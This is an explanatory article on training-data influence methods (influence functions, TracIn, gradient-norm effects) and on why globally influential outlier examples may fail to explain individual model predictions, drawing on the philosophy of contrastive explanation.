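# Global and local relevance in example-based explanations: when the most influential training examples do not explain a prediction

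## How a training example's influence on a prediction is measured

An example-based explanation accounts for one prediction of a machine-learning model by showing some of the model's training data. For example, an image classifier might be trained on photographs that people have labelled. When it labels a new photograph, the user sees the label and a few training photographs chosen for their bearing on that label. The new photograph is the test input, meaning the input whose prediction is being explained.

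In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) describe a small neural network that sorts photographs into ten classes and misclassifies a red truck as a car. The explanation consists of five training images, including red cars of much the same shade and shape as the truck. From these images, a user can infer that the mistake likely happened because the truck resembles cars in the training set.

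To choose the five images, a method scores each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and shows the top-ranked ones. The row of red cars comes from a corrected version of a score called influence, which is how much the loss on the test input changes when a training example is given more or less weight in training. The score is corrected because an example can have a large influence on one prediction simply by affecting the model's behaviour on many inputs.

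### Loss, gradient and training

A classifier of this kind is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. The one that misclassified the truck has 24,234 parameters. Given an image, the formula produces a probability for each class, and the loss measures how badly those probabilities fit a particular label. The usual loss in classification is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the average loss over all n training examples.

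The gradient of the loss on one example lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss, and training consists of many such steps. At the minimum, the average gradient over the training set is zero. The gradients of the individual examples are generally not zero, but they cancel out. If one example is removed, the remaining gradients no longer cancel, so training arrives at different parameters and the loss on the test input changes.

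### Leave-one-out retraining

The direct way to measure a training example's influence on a prediction is to train the model twice, once on all the data and once without the example, and compare the loss on the test input. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace this procedure to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg in 1982. They define leave-one-out influence as the test loss without the example minus the test loss with it. This value is positive if removing the example raises the loss, which means the example helped the prediction, and negative if the example hurt it.

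The definition needs no theory and applies to any kind of model, but measuring the influence of all n training examples takes n + 1 training runs, or 50,001 for CIFAR-10. Modern training also involves chance, in the starting parameters and the order of the data, so part of the difference between two runs is not caused by removing the example.

### The influence function

The influence function estimates a training example's effect on a prediction without retraining the model. It comes from robust statistics, the study of how much a few bad observations can distort an estimate. Frank Hampel introduced it in 1974, and Louis Jaeckel had independently developed the same method two years earlier. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to explain the predictions of machine-learning models.

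The calculation starts from a gentler change than deletion. In ordinary training every example has the weight 1/n. Suppose example i gets the weight 1/n + ε instead, with ε very small, and let g_i be the gradient of its loss at the trained parameters. The extra weight adds a pull of ε g_i, and the parameters must move until the pulls cancel again. A small move Δ changes the average gradient by HΔ, where H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the average training loss. Balance therefore requires HΔ + ε g_i = 0, which gives

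Δ = −ε H⁻¹ g_i

The move changes the loss on the test input by about g_testᵀΔ, where g_test is the gradient of the test loss and the product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Substituting for Δ gives a change of −ε g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_i. The influence of example i on the test input is this expression without the factor −ε:

influence = g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

Deleting the example corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted rise in test loss is the influence divided by n. As with leave-one-out retraining, scores are positive for helpful examples and negative for harmful ones. Barshan and colleagues use this sign convention. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front of the formula, as does *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), so their scores for helpful examples are negative.

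The factor g_i is the training example's pull on the parameters, and it is usually large when the model fits the example badly. The test gradient g_test shows which parameter changes matter for the test input. The Hessian describes curvature, or how sharply the average training loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum in each direction. Its inverse converts the pull into a parameter movement, which is larger in directions where the training loss is nearly flat than in those where it rises steeply. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points.

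A model with two parameters might have a curvature of 4 along the first and 0.25 along the second, with no interaction between them. If a training example has gradient (1, 1), applying H⁻¹ divides each entry by its curvature and gives (0.25, 4). The example's influence is then 0.25 on a test input with gradient (1, 0) and 4 on one with gradient (0, 1). The second influence is sixteen times as large, although both test gradients have the same length and the same alignment with the training gradient. On a test input with gradient (0, −1), the influence is −4, which means the same example is harmful to that prediction.

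Koh and Liang tested what the Hessian contributes using logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out H⁻¹, every training 7 appeared helpful for a test image of a 7 and every training 1 appeared harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so the product of any two images is never negative either. With H⁻¹ included, many of the training 7s turned out to be harmful, so influence is not the same as resemblance. In another of their experiments, on photographs of dogs and fish, some of the training images that most helped a neural network recognise a fish showed dogs.

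### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the training loss is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. This guarantees that H has an inverse. The derivation also assumes that training has converged to that point, because otherwise the pulls do not cancel. Logistic regression with a suitable penalty on large parameters meets both assumptions, but neural networks generally meet neither. Their loss has many low points and can be flat or even curve downwards in some directions, and engineers often stop training early to save money or avoid overfitting.

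The standard fix is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction so that the inverse exists. Damping also changes the influence scores, most of all along flat directions. In the two-parameter model, λ = 0.75 raises the curvatures to 4.75 and 1, so the influence score of 4 falls to 1 while the score of 0.25 barely changes.

A second repair replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to a change in the parameters. For each training input, one draws a label from the model's predicted probabilities, takes the gradient of that label's log-probability, and multiplies the gradient by its transpose to form a matrix. The Fisher matrix is the average of these matrices over labels and inputs. Because it is an average of squares, it never has negative curvature. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026),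 in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, show that for the usual classification loss it equals the Gauss–Newton matrix, a simplified Hessian that treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters. The Fisher matrix approximates the Hessian when the training labels follow the model's probabilities, and Barshan and colleagues found that using either matrix selects similar examples in practice.

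How well the repaired formula works depends on what its predictions are compared with. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes after retraining. For a convolutional network that had not converged, they added damping and still found a correlation of 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. But that network had only 2,616 parameters, and they retrained it starting from its already trained parameters instead of from scratch.

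*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae et al., 2022) divides the mismatch between influence-function estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Three accounted for most of it: the difference between retraining from scratch and continuing from the trained parameters, the effect of damping, and the fact that training had not converged. The other two, the errors from the linear approximation and from solving for the inverse, were at least ten times smaller for most networks. The formula agrees well with a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how the parameters would respond to the removal of an example if both they and the predictions on the training data had to stay near their current values. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) interprets influence estimates in the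 same way for large language models.

For neural networks, an influence score describes how the trained model responds, but it poorly predicts what a new training run would produce. The score can still help explain a prediction, because the prediction came from that same trained model. There is also some evidence that the rankings carry over to retraining when many examples are removed at once. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, fine-tuned the language model BERT on 10,000 examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Removing the most helpful tenth for a given test input and retraining cut the model's confidence in its prediction by 11.6% on average, while removing a random tenth left it almost unchanged. On a second task, judging whether a text is positive or negative, the drops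 were 6.0% and 1.7%, respectively. However, a tenth of 10,000 examples is a thousand, so the result is weaker support for the exact order of the top five.

### TracIn: adding up the steps of training

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which avoids the Hessian by following the training run. A training step on example i moves the parameters by −η g_i, where η is the step size, and so lowers the loss on the test input by about η g_i · g_test. TracIn adds up these reductions. Replaying every step would take too much computation, so the practical version sums η g_i · g_test over a handful of checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training, and recomputes both gradients at each one. Positive scores again mark helpful examples. The method does not require convexity or convergence, but its derivation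 assumes plain gradient descent, so it is less exact for the more elaborate optimisers in common use. It measures how much an example contributed to the fall in test loss over the course of training, rather than the effect of deleting that example. If a data set contains two near-identical images, for instance, deleting one may change nothing because the other has much the same effect on training, whereas TracIn can give both a positive score.

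### Which label the loss refers to

All of these scores require a label for the test input, because the loss is calculated from it. A developer who wants to know why the model performs badly will use the true label. To explain a prediction, Han and colleagues use the label that the model predicted, and a positive score then means that removing the training example would reduce the model's confidence in that prediction. For the red truck that the model classified as a car, the helpful examples under the label "truck" are those that push the model towards the correct answer, while under "car" they are those that support the mistake and so help explain it. In logistic regression with two classes, the gradients for the two labels point in exactly opposite directions, so switching the label swaps the helpful and harmful examples. In practice, the true label of a new input is often unknown, which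 leaves only the predicted label to use.

### Prototypes answer a different question

A handful of training examples can also summarise a whole data set. Barshan and colleagues mention two methods of this kind: Bien and Tibshirani's selection of prototypes from 2011, and a 2016 method by Kim and colleagues that adds atypical examples, or "criticisms", to the typical ones. A coreset, a small weighted subset that can stand in for all the data when computing the loss, serves a similar purpose. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a coreset as a set of points sufficient for a task, while most influence methods look for necessary points, those whose absence would hurt even with the rest of the data in place. Coreset methods also often keep one of two equally important examples and drop the other as redundant, whereas an influence ranking tends to score them alike.

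An explanation of one prediction, unlike a summary of the data set, should depend on the test input. In the influence function, only g_test depends on it. The remaining factor, H⁻¹g_i, is the same for every prediction. When this factor is very large, as it often is for outliers and mislabelled images, the same training example can reach the top of the list for test inputs that have little in common.

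## Why some training examples rank high for many different inputs

A training example can have a large influence on a prediction because it moves the parameters a long way or because it moves them in a direction that matters for the test input. Only the second reason is specific to the prediction.

### Length times length times cosine

The dot product of two vectors equals the length of the first, times the length of the second, times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. To write influence in this form, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, divide the inverse Hessian evenly between the two gradients. They multiply each gradient g by H^(−1/2), the matrix that gives H⁻¹ when applied twice. With φ = H^(−1/2) g as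 the scaled gradient,

influence = |φ_test| × |φ_i| × cos(φ_test, φ_i)

where the bars stand for length. In the earlier model with curvatures of 4 and 0.25, the scaling divides the first entry of a gradient by 2 and the second by 0.5, so the training gradient (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 2).

The length of the test gradient is the same for every training example, so it has no effect on the ranking. Example j therefore outranks example i when |φ_j| cos(φ_test, φ_j) is greater than |φ_i| cos(φ_test, φ_i). Hanawa and colleagues give a simpler condition that guarantees this:

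|φ_i| < |φ_j| cos(φ_test, φ_j)

The condition does not include the cosine for example i because that cosine can never exceed 1. When the condition holds, j outranks i however well i is aligned with the test input. If φ_j is ten times as long as φ_i, a cosine above 0.1 for j is enough, which allows an angle of up to 84 degrees. If φ_j is a hundred times as long, the cosine only has to exceed 0.01.

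Gradient norms, unlike cosines, have no upper limit. Hammoudeh and Lowd note in their survey that these norms can vary by several orders of magnitude across a training set, so a relevant example with a small gradient may need a cosine larger by the same factor to outrank one with a large gradient. Hanawa and colleagues found that few training images had extremely large gradient norms in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, yet the influence function's top-ranked examples came from this group regardless of the test image's class.

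### An outlier at the top of both lists

Suppose a model has two parameters and its Hessian is the identity matrix, so the curvature is 1 in every direction and the scaled gradients equal the original gradients. The loss on test input A has the gradient (1, 0.1), so it depends mostly on the first parameter. The loss on test input B has the gradient (0.1, 1), so it depends mostly on the second. The training set includes an outlier and two ordinary examples, one that matches A and one that matches B.

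| Training example | Gradient | Length | Influence on A | Influence on B | Cosine with A | Cosine with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | (6, 6) | 8.49 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary, matches A | (2, 0.2) | 2.01 | 2.02 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary, matches B | (0.2, 2) | 2.01 | 0.4 | 2.02 | 0.20 | 1 |

The outlier's influence on A is 6 × 1 + 6 × 0.1 = 6.6, while the matching ordinary example's is only 2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 2.02. The ordinary example's gradient points in exactly the same direction as A's, whereas the outlier's has a cosine of only 0.77 with it. The outlier ranks first because its gradient is 4.2 times as long as the ordinary example's. It would still rank first for both A and B if its gradient shrank to (1.84, 1.84), which is about 1.3 times as long. An explanation that showed only the top example would therefore be the same for A and B, although the cosine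 between their gradients is only 0.2. Ranking by cosine instead puts the matching ordinary example first for each input.

Long gradients produce large negative scores too. On a test input with gradient (−1, −0.1), the outlier scores −6.6 and is the most harmful of the three examples. On one with gradient (1, −1), it scores zero because its effects through the two parameters cancel. So an outlier does not affect every prediction, but Barshan and colleagues point out that an example that moves the parameters a long way is likely to have a large influence on a wide range of test inputs. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, only 2,279 different training images ranked first across 10,000 test images.

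### Why badly fitted examples have long gradients

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on a training example is the product of how fast the loss changes with the model's output and how fast the output changes with the parameters. The first factor depends on how well the model fits the example.

In two-class logistic regression, the gradient for a training example has length (1 − p)|x|, where x is the list of input values and p is the probability that the model gives to the training label. If two images have the same |x|, one whose label gets a probability of 0.1 has a gradient ninety times as long as one whose label gets 0.99. Mislabelled images tend to have long gradients, because the correctly labelled images around them train the model to give the wrong label a low probability. Koh and Liang point out that the factor 1 − p in their formula for logistic regression gives high-loss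 examples more influence and allows outliers to dominate the parameters.

The factor 1 − p never exceeds 1, so in classification the outliers stand out largely because the gradients of well-fitted examples shrink towards zero. In least-squares regression, the corresponding factor is proportional to the residual, the gap between the true and predicted values. The residual has no upper limit, so a single outlier can shift the parameters arbitrarily far.

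*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) proves a general version of this link between loss and gradient. The theorem covers models with a single output and a loss that is twice differentiable and strictly convex in that output. The loss must also be either decreasing or even (symmetric around zero). Under these conditions, if one example has a lower loss than another, the slope of its loss with respect to the output is also smaller in magnitude.

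This is because the slope of a strictly convex function always increases from left to right. If the loss decreases everywhere, its slope is negative and rises towards zero as the loss falls. The logistic loss behaves this way when the output is measured in the direction of the correct label. If the loss is symmetric about zero, its lowest point is at zero, and both the loss and its steepness grow with distance from there. The squared loss behaves this way as a function of the residual.

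Gradient-based influence estimators give low scores to training examples that the model predicts confidently, whether or not those examples matter for the prediction being explained. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this a "low-loss penalty".

The theorem orders only the first factor, so the full gradients need not follow the same order. In logistic regression, an image with p = 0.8 and |x| = 10 has a gradient of length 2, while one with p = 0.6 and |x| = 4 has a higher loss but a gradient of length 1.6. With more than two classes, even the first factor can depart from the order. If a model gives three classes the probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the first class is the label, the slope with respect to the three outputs is (−0.5, 0.5, 0), with length 0.71. If the probabilities are 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, the loss is slightly higher, but the slope is (−0.52, 0.26, 0.26), with length 0.64. Hammoudeh and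 Lowd note that the ordering generally holds for multiclass losses, with exceptions.

Experiments on images support the general pattern. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) describes a test on handwritten digits, some of them deliberately mislabelled. For an image of a 5, the most helpful training examples could include a different digit mislabelled as a 5, because such examples can have large gradients. After the researchers scaled all gradients to the same length, the top three examples were 5s written in a similar style. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes the same problem with newer image models, where influence functions often returned outliers or high-loss images.

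Factors other than bad fit also affect gradient norms. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) reports that the norms of mislabelled examples stood out more sharply from those of clean examples in networks with batch normalization than in networks without it. Batch normalization is a common step that rescales a network's internal signals. In language models, the length of a training answer can also affect the norm. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, compares gradients by cosine to keep answer length from dominating the selection.

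### Two ways of being global

A training example is globally influential if reweighting it changes the model's behaviour on many inputs. This can happen either because its gradient is long or because its gradient points in a direction that many test gradients share. In the second case, the example can rank high for many inputs even if its gradient is short, and dividing each gradient by its length does not remove the example from the top ranks.

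Dividing out gradient lengths can move a training example to the top of the ranking for several inputs if its gradient lies along a direction they share. Suppose a model has three parameters and an identity Hessian, and two test inputs have the gradients (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), which both point mostly along the first parameter. One training example has the gradient (1, 0, 0), which lies along this common direction, and two others have the gradients (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2). By influence, the second example ranks first for the first test input and the third ranks first for the other, each with a score of 5. The common-direction example scores 3 on both. However, its cosine with each test input is 0.95, while the best cosine of the other two is 0.71. Ranking by cosine therefore puts the common-direction example first for both test inputs.

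The gradients of different examples can easily share a direction. For a linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show that the gradient cosine of two examples is the cosine between their prediction errors times the cosine between their inputs. The cosine between the errors is never negative when the two examples have the same label. The cosine between the inputs is never negative either if they are images with no negative pixel values. The gradient of every training image of a 7 is then aligned to some degree with the gradient of every test image that the model labels as a 7.

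*Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two effects separately in models that generate music. The researchers fine-tuned two sizes each of MusicGen and InspireMusic on 30,000 ten-second segments of music, had each model generate 480 pieces, and scored every segment for every piece. They then put the scores for each piece on a common scale and averaged each segment's scores over all 480 pieces. They call this average the global level, and they calculated how much of the total variation in scores it accounted for.

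With plain dot products of gradients, the global level accounted for 11% to 40% of the variation, depending on the model, compared with about 0.2% expected by chance. Replacing the dot product with the cosine, which removes all differences in gradient norm, changed these figures by less than half a percentage point. The global scores had almost no rank correlation with the gradient norms (between −0.06 and 0.15 for the dot product).

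The weak correlation is only limited evidence that gradient length has little effect. A long gradient makes positive scores more positive and negative scores more negative, so it can have a strong effect without producing a consistent upward or downward trend. The comparison with the cosine avoids this problem and shows that differences in length contributed little to the global level in these models. The global scores instead followed the segments' alignment with the average direction of the 480 output gradients. This is largely true by definition for the dot product and the cosine, but the pattern also appeared, more weakly, with methods that account for curvature.

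Those methods gave smaller global shares. With LoGra, which approximates the Hessian from the training gradients, the global share was 6% to 13%. This is probably because a direction common to many training gradients has a high estimated curvature, so the inverse Hessian shrinks the gradients' components along it. The influence function therefore partly corrects for shared directions, but it doesn't correct for long gradients. Doubling the length of a training gradient doubles its influence on every test input, whatever the Hessian.

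The music results are consistent with those from image classifiers, because which cause of global relevance matters more depends on the model and its data. In the classifiers, a few badly fitted images had far longer gradients than the rest. Each music segment's loss covers ten seconds of sound, and there are no class labels to get wrong.

### Self-influence, leverage and value

Three other quantities describe a training example without reference to a particular test input and are easy to confuse with global influence.

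Self-influence is the influence of a training example on its own loss. It equals g_iᵀH⁻¹g_i, the squared length of the scaled gradient. In the two-parameter example, the outlier has a self-influence of 72 and each ordinary example has 4.04. Mislabelled examples tend to score high because, as Zhu and Cangelosi explain, the model has to adjust to fit them, while the rest of the data already supports the clean ones. Garima and colleagues used self-influence to look for labelling errors. They changed the labels of 10% of a training set and sorted the examples by self-influence, expecting the altered ones to appear near the top.

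A training example can have high self-influence and still affect few test inputs. If a third parameter matters only for one unusual training image with gradient (0, 0, 9), that image has a self-influence of 81 but no influence on any test input that does not use the parameter. The example with gradient (1, 0, 0) had a self-influence of only 1 but affected both test inputs because their gradients share that direction.

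Leverage comes from linear regression and measures how unusual an example's input is compared with the other inputs, ignoring its label. Suppose three training points lie exactly on the line y = 2x, at x = 1, 2 and 3, and a fourth is at x = 5. For a line through the origin, the fourth point's leverage is its squared input divided by the sum of all the squared inputs, or 25/39 = 0.64. If its y-value is 10, it lies on the line, so its residual and influence are both zero. If its y-value is 1.2, like that of an example outlier in Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey, the slope of the fitted line falls from 2 to 0.87. Large influence here requires both leverage and a residual. Leverage can also hide an outlier, because a point that pulls the line towards itself makes its own residual smaller.

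An example's value to overall accuracy depends on whether it helps or harms predictions. One common approach is to average its influence over a held-out set of inputs. An example that strongly helps one prediction and harms another by the same amount can average to zero. The global level that Han, Liu and colleagues calculate is an average of this kind, so it can miss such an example. A change in loss may also leave accuracy unchanged, because predictions can become more or less confident without switching class.

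### True effect or exaggeration

Researchers disagree about whether outliers dominate training as much as influence scores indicate. The evidence that they do is strongest for simple models. Koh and Liang tried leaving the training-loss factor out of the influence formula for logistic regression, where influence scores closely match the results of retraining. Without it, the formula overestimated the influence of many points whose score should have been near zero. The factor that favours badly fitted examples therefore makes the estimates more accurate in this setting.

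To check the wider effects of removing a training example, Barshan and colleagues retrained the logistic regression with the same random seed. For each of 100 test digits, they removed the most helpful example as ranked either by influence or by their corrected score. Removing the example chosen by influence moved the parameters about ten times as far.

In linear regression, the influence function can understate an outlier's effect. For the four points above, it predicts that deleting the outlier will raise the slope from 0.87 to 1.28, but the slope returns to 2. The formula holds the curvature fixed, but deleting a high-leverage point removes much of it. The true change is larger than the prediction by a factor of 1/(1 − leverage), or about 2.8 here.

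Hammoudeh and Lowd accept that large gradients have large effects on a model, but they argue that the approximations behind practical estimators "go too far" and overlook influential examples with small gradients. In one of their experiments, a small group of training images determined a prediction, even though each image had a very small loss and the usual estimators ranked them low.

Part of this disagreement is about what influence should measure. If a model learns something from a hundred near-identical images, it fits all of them well, and each has a small gradient. Each image correctly gets a low leave-one-out score, even though deleting all hundred would change the prediction. An outlier has no near-copies to take its place, so removing it has a large effect. Ranking examples individually will therefore favour the outlier over the group, however accurate the estimates are.

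The objection also concerns timing, because the influence function uses gradients from the end of training, when the model has learned the easy examples and their losses are low. Earlier in training, the same examples may have had large gradients and strongly affected the parameters. TracIn can capture some of this contribution, but each of its terms still favours examples with a high loss at that term's checkpoint.

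Retraining is a less reliable test for neural networks. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) compares influence scores for 200 test examples across models trained from different random starting points. All the methods were very sensitive to the starting point, and leave-one-out retraining and influence functions were among the least stable. An outlier that dominates the rankings in one training run may therefore not do so in the next.

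Removing many examples at once gives a clearer signal. Han, Liu and colleagues deleted the 3,000 segments with the highest global scores and fine-tuned their music models again. In all four models, the average log-likelihood per token of the generated pieces, a measure of the probability the model assigns to them, fell more than it did after deleting 3,000 random segments. The extra drop was small, at 0.001 to 0.015 for the dot-product scores. Global influence can therefore persist after retraining, but in those models it came mainly from a shared direction. The test does not show how much of a single outlier's apparent dominance in a neural network would also persist.

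## The argument that globally influential examples do not explain a particular prediction

An outlier that ranks first for many inputs is a practical problem when someone shows it to a user as an explanation. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. One organisation used influence functions to explain insurance risk models, hoping to show each driver which past drivers had most affected the prediction. The calculation was slow, and many of the drivers it returned were outliers who affected every prediction, so the organisation could not use the explanations in practice.

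Barshan and colleagues make a similar complaint about handwritten digits. In one of their illustrations, a single badly fitted training image is the most helpful example for a whole row of different test digits. They argue that this is not an intuitive explanation and may undermine the user's trust. Their reasoning can be set out in four premises:

1. The user wants to know why this input received this prediction.
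2. An answer must bear on what sets this input apart from others.
3. A training example that ranks first for many unrelated inputs does not bear on what sets this one apart.
4. The user takes the examples on display to be the specific grounds of this prediction.

If all four hold, the explanation can do harm. A user who accepts the example forms a false belief about what the prediction is based on, while one who finds it absurd may lose trust in a sound prediction.

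### One mislabelled digit behind two predictions

Suppose a linear classifier sorts handwritten digits, and its training set contains a 4 mislabelled as a 9. The model gives this image a probability of 0.9 of being a 4 and 0.1 of being a 9. It predicts that test input A is a 9 and test input B is a 7, each with probability 0.7. In both cases it assigns the remaining 0.3 to the class 4.

If the curvature is 1 in every direction, the influence of a training image on a test input is the dot product of their prediction errors times the dot product of their pixels. The prediction error is the vector of the model's class probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the label, which for a test input is the predicted class. In this example, every training image has a pixel dot product of 1 with both test inputs, so only the prediction errors affect the comparison.

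| Training image | Error on 4 | Error on 7 | Error on 9 | Influence on A | Influence on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mislabelled as 9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary 9 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Ordinary 7 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.03 |

The mislabelled image ranks first for both inputs, although the model predicts 9 for A and 7 for B. Training on it raises the score for 9 relative to 4 on similar images. The class 4 is the main alternative in both cases, so lowering its score makes both predictions more likely.

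Whether the mislabelled image explains either prediction depends on the comparison the user has in mind. Giving the image a small extra weight ε raises the model's score for 9 by 0.9ε, lowers its score for 4 by 0.9ε and leaves its score for 7 unchanged. These are the scores before the model converts them to probabilities. The extra weight affects four possible questions as follows:

| Question | Effect of the extra weight |
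|---|---|
| Why is A a 9 rather than a 4? | The lead of 9 over 4 grows by 1.8ε |
| Why is B a 7 rather than a 4? | The lead of 7 over 4 grows by 0.9ε |
| Why is B a 7 rather than a 9? | The lead of 7 over 9 shrinks by 0.9ε |
| Why is A a 9 when B is a 7? | The score for 9 gains 0.9ε on the score for 7, for both inputs |

On the last question, the mislabelled image pushes A and B in the same direction by the same amount, so it cannot explain the difference between them. An ordinary 9 that shared many pixels with A and none with B would explain it better. Its effect on A would be only an eighteenth of the mislabelled image's, but it would have no effect on B. The third premise is therefore correct for comparisons between inputs.

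It can fail for comparisons between labels. The mislabelled image raises 9 relative to 4 for A more than any ordinary image does, so a user who expected a 4 would learn something from seeing it. The second premise excludes such comparisons, but people do ask for them. Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, interviewed ten practitioners, including a doctor who had used heatmaps that highlight parts of a scan. The doctor complained that a highlighted region did not show why the diagnosis was atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and not pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around it.

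Ordinary influence scores are also an imprecise answer to the doctor's question, because the loss combines all the rival labels into one number. An example can rank high for B because it makes 4 less likely, even though it also makes 7 less likely relative to 9. To explain why a model predicted one label rather than another, a method would have to measure each training example's effect on the gap between the model's scores for those two labels.

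### Oxygen, sparks and shared causes

The second premise has a long history in the philosophy of explanation. Lipton observes in *Making a Difference* that oxygen and a spark are both causes of a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. He accounts for this by treating many why-questions as contrastive, meaning that they ask why one thing happened rather than an alternative, called the foil. To explain the contrast, one cites a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the foil's case. If Smith and Jones both had syphilis but only Smith developed paresis, a late complication of the disease, then syphilis is a cause of Smith's paresis but does not explain why Smith rather than Jones developed it.

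*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews the psychological evidence for this view and applies the view to AI. In Miller's example, a program sorts images of arthropods by their features. Having six legs is part of what makes an animal a fly, but it does not explain why the program chose "fly" rather than "beetle", because beetles also have six legs. The number of eyes does explain it. Miller also distinguishes between discounting a possible cause and backgrounding it. People discount a cause when another hypothesis makes it less likely to have been a cause at all, and background it when it remains a cause but does not help answer the question, for instance because the foil shares it. The argument about outliers is an argument for backgrounding them.

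But Lipton's condition, applied strictly, rules out every training example as an explanation of why two inputs received different predictions, because the same model, trained on the same examples, made both. The inputs differ, and so does each training example's influence on the two predictions. The second premise therefore has to be a matter of degree. An example helps to explain a prediction to the extent that its influence on this input exceeds its influence on others. This requirement is weaker than Lipton's, and it leaves open which other inputs to compare with. A training digit that affects all 9s and nothing else is specific when the comparison includes other digits, but not when it includes only 9s.

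The comparison with oxygen is also imperfect in two respects. First, a fire cannot burn without oxygen, whereas most predictions would still hold without their top-ranked example. If the training set in the digit example has 10,000 images, deleting the mislabelled one corresponds to ε = −0.0001, which changes the 0.85 lead of 9 over 4 by about 0.0002. Second, Miller reports the psychologist Denis Hilton's view that oxygen is a poor explanation partly because everyone presupposes it. A user does not presuppose that the training set contains a mislabelled 4, so this may be news to them.

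### Three separate claims about outliers

Critics of raw influence rankings often make several complaints at once. Barshan and colleagues describe the top-ranked outliers as "otherwise unrelated to the test sample", less specific to it and less intuitive. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) calls them "irrelevant and non-specific". The claims that these examples are unrelated, less specific and less intuitive each need different evidence.

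The argument may mean that the example is not a cause of the prediction. In that case, reweighting the example would not change the prediction, and its high influence score would be an estimation error. Retraining can test this, though less reliably for neural networks. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work which found that removing one example has no statistically significant effect in modern neural networks. If so, the argument applies to typical examples as much as to outliers. The remedy would be a better estimator or a larger group of examples.

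The four premises support the conclusion that the example is a cause of the prediction, but not one specific to it. The mislabelled 4 fits this description in comparisons between inputs. Establishing this requires evidence from many test inputs, because an example's influence on one input cannot show whether it affects the others. The remedy is to change the ranking to account for the example's effect on other inputs.

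**The example is a specific cause, but the user cannot interpret it.** The dog photographs that helped Koh and Liang's network recognise a fish may be of this kind. Such an image may affect predictions for a narrow set of inputs through a shared background or texture that a person would not notice. Only studies with people can establish how often this happens. Dividing out the example's global effect would not help, because that effect is already small. The user would need to see which features of the training image matter.

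Because influence is not the same as resemblance, how an image looks does not settle any of the three claims.

An example's rank also depends on which effect is measured. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a set of training examples by how much more uncertain the model becomes about the test input without them. The score is meant to give credit for reducing uncertainty rather than for label noise. A mislabelled image might rank low by this measure and high by influence on the loss, without contradiction, because it would affect the loss but not the uncertainty.

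### Abnormal causes and general explanations

People often explain events by citing whatever was abnormal, which seems to be a reason to cite outliers, such as mislabelled digits, when explaining a prediction. Miller gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger's explosion in 1986. Faulty seals explain it better than oxygen in the atmosphere, because oxygen is present at every launch and faulty seals are not. He also describes an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky in which participants read about Mr Jones, a driver who dies in a crash. Participants who read that Jones had taken an unusual route home tended to imagine him taking the usual one. When they read that he had left early, more of them imagined him leaving on time.

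But the faulty seals were abnormal among shuttle launches, which were the cases being compared. The mislabelled digit is abnormal among training images, whereas the user is comparing predictions. Because the digit influences every prediction the model makes, it is more like the oxygen than the seals in that comparison.

The objection succeeds for a different comparison. Suppose a second model, trained on corrected labels, classifies A as a 4. Someone who asks why the first model chose 9 is then comparing two training sets. The mislabelled digit is in only one of them, so it meets Lipton's condition.

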